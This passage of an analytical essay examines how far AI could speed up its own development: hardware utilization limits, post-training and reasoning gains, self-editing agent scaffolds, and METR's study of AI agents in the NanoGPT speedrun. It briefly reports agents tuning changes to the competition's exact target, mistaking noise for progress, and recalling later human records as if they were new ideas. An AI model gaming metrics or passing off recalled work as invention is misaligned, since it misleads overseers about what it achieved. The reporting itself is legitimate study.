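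The work then has to be spread across thousands of GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B's parameters alone take up 810 gigabytes, ten times the memory of an H100. Meta's engineers split individual matrices between GPUs, gave different layers to different GPUs, ran separate batches of text in parallel and, in the long-context stage, split each long text between GPUs. When they went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384, training fell from 43 to 41 percent of the chips' peak speed, but total speed rose 1.86-fold. Without the parallel code, most of those chips would have been useless for training a single model, but the gain is recorded only as an increase in compute.

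### Ceilings on faster code

Because hardware use cannot exceed 100 percent, a system at 50 percent can gain at most a factor of two from faster code. Llama's training run, at 41 percent, could have gained at most a factor of 2.4. In practice the limit is lower, because chips also spend time moving data. In the million-token test on Llama, each GPU performed 502 trillion operations a second out of a peak of 800 trillion. The attention routine on its own reached 540 trillion, only 8 percent more.

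Other optimizations have limits too. Developers can store each number in fewer bits, but no fewer than one. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact attention method can have memory traffic that grows more slowly than FlashAttention's across all sizes of fast memory. Later methods can still improve on FlashAttention by constant factors or by approximating attention, but gains like FlashAttention's can't continue indefinitely.

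In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that optimization might make a sloppy early program 20 times faster, and might still yield a threefold speedup many months later. Hardware utilization across the industry has improved much less. A commenter on his essay lists utilization of 30 percent on a single GPU in 2019, 46 percent on about 6,000 chips in 2022, 55 percent on 12,000 GPUs in 2024 and 39 percent on 32,000 in 2025. Despite six years of hard work by engineers, utilization rose by less than a factor of two because larger clusters kept creating new delays.

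### Counting the same gain twice

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and uses 60 percent of their computing capacity, the equivalent of 6,000 fully used chips. It doubles the cluster to 20,000 chips, but communication delays cut usage to 40 percent, the equivalent of 8,000 fully used chips. Its engineers then rewrite the code and bring usage back to 60 percent, which raises the equivalent to 12,000.

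The laboratory now has twice as much compute as before. Someone could record the purchase as a doubling of compute and the rewrite as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, then multiply them to get a threefold gain, which would count the rewrite twice. Counting the operations actually performed avoids this mistake, but it doesn't show that the laboratory would have had a third less compute without the engineers' work.

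Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting inflates a well-known estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. His team had estimated in 2020 that algorithms improved 1.68-fold a year. He thought the rate had probably risen since then, noted that the 2020 figure left out hardware and efficiency, and guessed that the current rate was "maybe ~4x/year".

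Fourfold progress a year would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds absurd. He thinks that even on a more generous reading, Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold, since three of the largest multipliers alone would give 1,000. He suggests that the total includes restored hardware use, gains that really come from new chips, and perhaps better data.

The double-counting criticism is plausible, but the 16,000-fold total is unfair to Amodei, who gave fourfold as the rate "today". If the rate was 1.68-fold a year for two years and then climbed steadily to fourfold over the next five, the total is only about 330-fold. It is still unclear what the estimate measures, because Amodei mentions hardware just before giving his figure without saying whether he included it, and he published no list of the multipliers. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

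### Dividing up a 600-fold saving

Byrnes tests his view on nanochat, the project that matches GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours, while nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s. His division of the roughly 600-fold saving is a guess:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
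| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Code optimized for the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The hardware factor is based on the assumption that computing per dollar grew by 30 percent a year for seven years, which is an industry trend rather than a comparison of the two chips. The factors have to multiply to 600, so if the hardware factor were really 12, the other three would multiply to 50 instead of 100. The data factor is at least of the same order as the 12-fold gain from newer text in the small-model experiment. The optimization factor is more doubtful. A commenter points out that code on TPUs tends to use much of the hardware's capacity, so GPT-2's original code may have left little room for improvement.

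Only the learning algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed, together by 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. All three software factors give a 100-fold gain, and hardware brings the total to 600-fold. The 330-fold reading of Amodei's estimate falls between these two totals, so he and Byrnes may disagree more about terminology than about what happened.

### What an excellent programmer of GPUs could gain

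If an AI rewrote a laboratory's training code and raised hardware use from 40 to 80 percent, the laboratory would get twice as many operations from the same chips. Buying chips at the past growth rate of fourfold a year would have given the same increase in six months. With the round exponents used earlier for the scaling law, doubling compute lowers the reducible loss by about 10 percent. That would be valuable for a few weeks' work, but the AI could not repeat it, because going from 80 to 100 percent use would add at most another 25 percent to the number of operations.

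An AI that writes software could gain more by making new designs practical. Dao and colleagues note that each new form of attention needs its own low-level routine, which takes considerable effort to write and may not work on the next generation of GPUs. Many earlier approximations of attention needed fewer operations but ran no faster, and few people adopted them. An AI that could quickly write a fast routine for any design would let researchers consider ideas that now look too slow. AI agents already do some of this optimization work. A design that needs less memory or fewer operations, as latent attention and mixture-of-experts do, can bring gains that the ceiling on hardware use doesn't limit. Someone still has to train models with the new design to find out whether it learns as well as the old one.

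If the supply of chips were frozen, an AI would also have less low-level work to do. Much of the past effort went into keeping hardware utilization near 40 percent as clusters grew from one GPU to tens of thousands, and its benefit was the extra compute from the new chips.

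## Gains from post-training, reasoning and agent scaffolds

Faster low-level code doesn't change a trained model's abilities, but better post-training or a better scaffold can improve what the model achieves without another pretraining run. These are therefore the ways an AI can try to improve itself with the least compute. Both have brought large gains, but part of each gain comes from compute that developers use after pretraining instead of during it.

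### Techniques from before reasoning models

The 2023 review *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* covers the main techniques of its time for improving a trained model. Most had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, meaning they improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and many had a gain above 20. Preparing a model to use a technique typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

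| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, which trains a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | No increase |
| Chain of thought, which prompts a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| A verifier, a model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
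| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | 80× |

Toolformer is the clearest case of a better method. It has 6.7 billion parameters, yet it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests without extra compute per answer. The other three techniques need far more inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model.

DeepMind's AlphaCode, a model for programming contests, shows how much inference compute alone can improve performance. A 300-million-parameter version that wrote a million candidate programs per problem did better than a 9-billion-parameter version that used the same techniques but wrote a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so the gain from writing more programs was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 100-fold.

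These figures probably overstate the techniques' benefits. The review relied on published results, and researchers may choose benchmarks that favor their own techniques. A high figure can also mean that extra pretraining hardly helps on that benchmark. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and ratings, had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but no gain on many standard language tests. Multiplying the gains together therefore wouldn't give a reliable measure of the gain in general ability.

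### What reasoning models added

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long chain of thought. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning. They fitted a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute a model without reasoning would have needed to match o1's score.

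On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1. Across several models and three science and mathematics tests, the estimated gain ranged from none to the equivalent of about 100 times as much pretraining compute, with a central estimate of around ten times. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to training compute.

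Ho and Berg had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, and they ignored other improvements made at the same time. Their tests also have answers a program can check, which makes it easier to train models for such tests. About a tenth of a wider set of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did little better than other models at writing fiction or working out where someone took a photograph.

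Users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, which makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. Ho and Berg assumed that the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and found that training and extended thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain was tenfold, each contributed a factor of about 3.2. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Switching it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20.

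Longer answers can use up the compute a developer saves on training. Suppose a developer uses a tenfold gain to replace a larger model with one that has about a third of the parameters and trains on about a third of the text. Each token then takes about a third as much compute to generate, but if the answers are 30 times as long, each answer takes about 9.5 times as much. The extra inference cancels the training saving once the developer has generated answers that would have taken the larger model roughly a third as many tokens as it was trained on. A company that ran large numbers of AI systems as researchers day and night could reach that point, and the extra inference would leave fewer chips for experiments.

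Returns to inference compute also diminish. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a comparison of 34 ways to use more compute on each answer, such as taking a majority vote or having several models debate. The most effective method improved on an ordinary chain of thought by 7.1 percentage points and used about 20 times the compute.

### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5

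OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on coding, search and many other tasks, although OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a shift toward post-training. Until late 2024, developers generally used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning techniques then made it worthwhile to scale up post-training, which had started so small that scaling it up still took relatively little compute.

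Epoch AI illustrates the saving by supposing that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model could match GPT-4.5's performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is as rough as Ho and Berg's estimate.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiment compute and post-training data while competitors were catching up. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You gives a commercial reason. He believes OpenAI saw that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster.

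GPT-5 is good evidence that a better model does not always need a larger training run. It is weaker evidence that progress can continue without more compute, because comparing training runs leaves out the compute used for experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The shift is also hard to repeat. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would require doubling total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected growth in training compute to resume with GPT-6. If the supply of chips were fixed, a laboratory could still move compute from pretraining to post-training,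 but it would soon have none left to move.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured what extra reinforcement learning buys. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on mathematics problems, and tracked the share of attempts that succeeded on problems they had held back. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

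R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that the rate approaches as compute grows. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, about the value for the paper's best recipe, reaching 90 percent of the possible gain takes three times M, and reaching 99 percent takes about ten times M.

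The curve helps distinguish the effect of a better training recipe from that of more compute. With a fixed recipe, more compute only moves a model along its curve toward the ceiling, A, whereas a better recipe changes the curve. For example, rounding errors can cause slight differences between the results of the programs that generate attempts and those of the programs that learn from them. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers in the model's last step, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. On the fitted curves, no amount of extra training with the old code would reach 0.61, so the fix has no finite compute-equivalent gain at that level.

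Most of the other changes tested had little effect on the ceiling and only helped models approach it sooner. The benefits also overlapped. With all the best choices combined, undoing the precision fix made little difference to a model with 8 billion parameters, though it still mattered for a larger one.

Scale also raised the performance that models could reach. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher final score. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. The two models differ in more than size, but the result suggests that a larger pretrained model still helps even when post-training is good.

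Some recipes that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones, just as an LSTM can look as good as a transformer in a small test. But Khatri and colleagues could often predict this from early results. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run closely predicted the next 50,000. Such predictions could help an AI choose between recipes without running each one to the end, although even the short runs took thousands of GPU-hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found predictions reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. It adds that performance usually plateaus only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford, so early estimates of the ceiling are uncertain.

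### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

A scaffold is an ordinary program, so a coding agent can edit its own scaffold. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. Since such proofs are impossible in practice, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead.

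The process starts with one simple agent, which consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each round then has four steps:

1. A selection program picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own attempts at the tasks and proposes a new feature.
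3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to another 140.

Every new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a later change may build on it. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents.

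An agent can change its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps, but not the selection program. The language model stays the same throughout.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public Python projects. The first agent had solved 20.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves tools to view selected lines and replace specific text. They had also started attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt. The final scores reflect both the better method of editing and the repeated attempts, which also use more inference compute.

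Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-improvement mattered by running a version in which the original agent made all the edits. Its progress tapered off quickly. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents, a small-scale version of the feedback that Good and Yudkowsky had in mind.

However, the first agent left a lot of room for improvement. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved only 19.0 percent of 200 tasks, while the best evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold written by people, scored 52.8 percent with the same model. The task sets may differ, but most of the 40-point gain seems to have come from catching up with a simple design. Switching mini-SWE-agent to Claude Opus 4.5 raised its score to 76.8 percent.

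### Whether the improvements transfer

Improvements to a scaffold are more useful if they work with other models and on other tasks. Several systems from 2026 test this. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its failures on several tasks, or its own attempt at a task with another agent's. The score of Alibaba's small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 68.3 to 78.3 percent. When they ran the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the evolved scaffold, its score rose from 45.0 to 75.0 percent.

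The larger gain for DeepSeek probably reflects mainly the starting scaffold, in which the larger model had done much worse than the small one. The samples are also small. With 60 tasks, a score of 70 percent has a standard error of about 6 points, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources allowed them few independent runs.

Transfer to other tasks is less reliable. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems that started from the same scaffold and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by its descendants' scores, tested their changes on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The paper's own system, ELITE, used no task results. It writes seven changes separately, reads the resulting code, and merges the changes that fit together.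 Automatic checks then confirm that the new agent still runs.

| Scaffold | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two systems that selected agents by their scores gained 27 to 28 points on the tasks they had practiced on and almost nothing elsewhere, which may partly reflect fitting the scaffold to the benchmark. ELITE gained nearly as much on SWE-bench Pro without seeing any results, so general repairs to the scaffold must have been able to produce a large part of the gain there. In a second comparison, with a Qwen model, the score-based systems' improvements did transfer somewhat, and each system gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

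An ELITE run cost about $8 and took five hours, compared with $45 and 43 hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine. If this kind of self-improvement could continue indefinitely, a shortage of chips would hardly slow it down.

### Signs of a plateau

In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues analyzed in detail, the first accepted change raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 81.7 percent. The next four accepted changes together added only 5 points, and two of them made the agent worse. In a separate test that started from mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, the score rose more gradually, from 71.7 to 83.3 percent over six accepted changes, so not every run has an early jump followed by slow progress. That pattern may be typical of a poor starting scaffold with a few obvious faults.

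*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an early agent of this kind, whose score rose from 17 to 53 percent on a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its developers struggled to get it to propose changes that were new, feasible and interesting, and poor early suggestions could hold back a whole run. More programming labor doesn't solve that problem, because the agent lacks good ideas.

It is unclear whether stronger models will make scaffolds less important. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that the advantage of complex scaffolds over mini-SWE-agent generally shrinks as models improve. OpenCode's advantage, for example, fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. But *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a study by Starace in which the most capable of five models gained the most from a better scaffold on the harder tasks. Scaffolds also still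 mattered for Claude Opus 4.5, a recent frontier model, which solved 45.9 percent of SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

A fair test of self-editing should also give the original agent the same compute. *Dalek* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues that did this. With equal budgets for feedback and inference, automatic changes to the scaffold did not consistently beat using more compute on each task. I think this is the most important result to replicate, because an agent that improves only by trying more often still needs more compute to improve.

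### The fixed model underneath

Gains from editing the scaffold could still compound if agents became better at finding improvements. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turns test results into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let agents edit that procedure too. The agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. Improvement procedures evolved on robotics and paper-review tasks then helped create better agents for grading mathematics solutions. The researchers caution that this does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

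Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that an agent built on a fixed model will eventually reach a limit, but its gains need not shrink steadily before then. New tools can let the agent make changes it could not make before, and so postpone diminishing returns. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it.

An agent would have to change its underlying model to raise the ceiling on its performance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this out of the Darwin Gödel Machine because training a model takes so much compute. Its 80 rounds of scaffold edits took two weeks. If each round also included a 100-day training run, the training would take about 22 years in sequence, or require 80 times as many chips as a single run to do it all in parallel.

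## What AI systems have contributed to AI research so far

Besides editing their own scaffolds, which leaves the underlying model unchanged, AI systems also work on the code that trains and runs models. An early example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Gemini, Google's language model, to write many variants of a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in one of Gemini's low-level routines. According to DeepMind's announcement, which METR quotes in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), this made the routine 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

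The overall saving is so small because the routine took up little of the training time. If its share was f, making it 1.23 times as fast saved

f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19f

of the total. Since the saving was 1 percent, f was about 5 percent. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the routine's running time to zero, training would have been only about 5 percent shorter.

Saving 1 percent of an expensive training run is worthwhile, but the compute in the largest runs has grown fourfold a year, a rate at which it rises by 1 percent in less than three days. Doubling the speed of training would take about 70 gains of this size. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, also credit AlphaEvolve with a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

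OpenAI reports larger gains in how efficiently its models run. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote the low-level code that runs it, which helped to cut the cost of serving users by 20 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its draft model, a small model that proposes the next few tokens so that the main model can check them in one pass instead of generating them one by one. It then launched and monitored the draft model's training and dealt with hardware failures. The new draft model made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. OpenAI can use the freed chips for research, but training the main model costs as much as before.

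### AI entries in a public competition

Companies rarely report failed attempts or how much people helped the AI. The public NanoGPT speedrun competition leaves a fuller record. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 GPUs. They may change the network design, the optimizer, the settings and the low-level code.

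In April 2026 METR classified all 77 records up to that March, with help from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and rated each by how hard the idea was to find. In less than two years, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others widely adopted | Muon, an optimizer that developers later used in much larger models |
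| Deep | A novel idea, or a surprising use of one from another field | Giving each layer extra information about pairs of neighboring tokens |
| Moderate | An adaptation that took expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases |
| Shallow | A new library or a changed setting | Upgrading PyTorch, a standard programming library |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, accounting for 89 percent of the doublings in speed. Many of them relied on harder work done elsewhere. Record 12, for example, gained 30 percent from FlexAttention, a sophisticated library that had just been released. METR also sorted the records by the source of their ideas. Methods taken directly from papers and libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations a factor of 3.0, and inventions made within the speedrun a factor of 1.6.

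Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent replaced slow Python loops with library calls and saved about 1.2 percent. Another merged two GPU operations and saved about 0.9 percent. Station, an agent system from Dualverse AI, made the most interesting find when it discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four records shallow or moderate, and none used an idea an agent had invented.

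Four records are too few to show that agents are worse than people at finding deep ideas. About a third of the records since January 2025 were inventions, so four picked at random would include no inventions about a fifth of the time. It is also unknown how much people guided the agents, how much compute the agents used, and how many of their attempts failed.

### What agents achieve for the money

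To compare agents with people more directly, METR estimated in July 2026 what each spends on an improvement. Two prolific contributors recalled working 142 hours on six records that sped up training by 9.8 percent in total, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised the results by 58 percent to match the contributors' accounts, which gave about 16 hours per 1 percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

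This figure could easily be too low. One contributor spent roughly another 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. Counting that time would roughly double the figure for his improvements. METR's estimate also leaves out the research behind the papers that contributors drew on.

METR then ran six models as agents on record 78, which trains in about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to about $10,000 on model calls and GPU time over five days. METR summarizes the outcome as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human labor would achieve the same improvement, and above which human labor would achieve more.

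| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up that held up when METR retested it | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Share of that speed-up the competition's maintainer would accept | About 60% | About 50% |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

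At METR's price for human labor, people could achieve these speed-ups for $2,500 to $3,750. The speed-ups are small regardless of that price, though the dollar value of the horizon depends heavily on it.

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no real improvements, because they had mistaken random variation in training time for progress. The newer models' results kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added only about the same amount as the last, so each extra dollar added less. GPU time for experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. METR thinks its setup wasted compute, but doubts that cheaper experiments would raise the maximum speed-up much.

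The maintainer liked some of the agents' work, especially GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the GPUs. He called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", which would be less useful for other models. He would reject several that worked only because they were tuned to the competition's exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss came within 0.001 of that target.

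Agents can also appear inventive when they are recalling human work. In runs that started from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named a method from a later record. METR excluded those runs from its results. It used record 78 for the main comparison and checked that none of the models knew of later records.

In November 2026 METR judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. METR based this mainly on the model's strong performance on a restricted version of the speedrun and on information from Anthropic. The July horizons therefore probably understate what current agents can do.

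### Why agents' gains level off

If an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, it might seem that running it ten times would beat the person on a budget of $10,000. Cunningham and Shetty explain why this fails by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, while an agent can reach only the low ones, a share λ of the total. The share of apples left on the tree is then

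λ·e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)·e^(−hH)

where H and A are the amounts spent on human and agent work, and h and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it does nothing for the high apples.

Suppose the possible improvements to an AI system are 100 apples on a tree, and an agent can reach the lowest 40. People have already picked half the apples at each height, leaving 20 low ones and 30 high ones. If one run of the agent finds 90 percent of the remaining low apples, it picks 18. A second run at the same cost finds fewer than two, and the agent can't reach the 30 high apples however often it runs. A better AI model can reach higher, so its release leads to another burst of improvements. In this example, each new AI model brings a one-time jump, after which people continue at their old rate, whereas in economic models of AI research,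 better AI usually makes progress permanently faster.

The availability of easy gains helps explain why agents do well on some tests and poorly on others. In Anthropic's standard test, Claude speeds up code that trains a small model. The average speed-up was about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. On AlgoTune, a benchmark of programs to speed up, one of the largest gains, 142-fold, came from replacing plain Python with calls to an optimized library. Such easy gains are hard to find in the NanoGPT speedrun, where people have spent two years looking for them.

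Cunningham and Shetty guess that an agent in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem as much as a professional would in a week, or perhaps a month. The July experiment suggests less, since Claude Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 corresponds to 22 hours of work at $150 an hour, or about three days.

Cunningham and Shetty note that the comparison with apples leaves out two ways agents could contribute more. When a human researcher designs a new network, every setting needs retuning, which is easy work for agents. Agents also help people with their research, and the two together may achieve more than either would alone.

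Public records of progress do not yet show much effect from either kind of work. By August 2026, METR had found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and software for solving optimization problems. Over the same period, discoveries of security flaws rose sharply. METR calls the contrast a puzzle, since AI systems have done well on individual optimization problems. Secrecy could explain part of the contrast, because laboratories have good reason to keep better training methods to themselves. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Claude Fable 5 model will help with building frontier language models, so outsiders may not have the best available help.

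### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also said that AI writes 80 percent of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*.

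OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, $600 is half the cost of an eight-hour workday. Willison notes that the median researcher's daily use was close to zero in February and climbed steeply from late July. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

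These figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much it speeds up their progress. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since it began counting in January 2025, but its compute supply had also grown. People still steer much of the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

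Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's research judgment. It found 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these points and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their answers with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 percent.

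The test is useful for comparing models with each other but poor for comparing them with people, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had made a bad choice. A model could make the better choice in most of these cases and still make worse decisions than people overall. With 129 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points.

Epoch AI looked for outside evidence in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three language models estimate how long each accepted change would take an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the 41 core contributors produced more than 24 hours of work by this measure on 8 percent of their working days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. The earlier figure is based on only two of 101 days, but the share was 1 percent or less for the rest of 2025, so the rise looks real. Epoch AI treats the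 estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic acknowledges that its 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that when code is easier to produce, people take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so Claude did not save the company four years of research.

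AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In an early 2025 METR experiment, the ten programmers for whom there was relevant data wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. The experiment also gave a reason to doubt what people say about their own productivity, because programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

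AI tools have improved a lot since then, but self-reports are still hard to check. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. In METR's survey, published in May 2026, respondents said that AI doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier experiment. METR has struggled to repeat that experiment because many programmers no longer want to do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for this reason, and AI probably helps most with those tasks.

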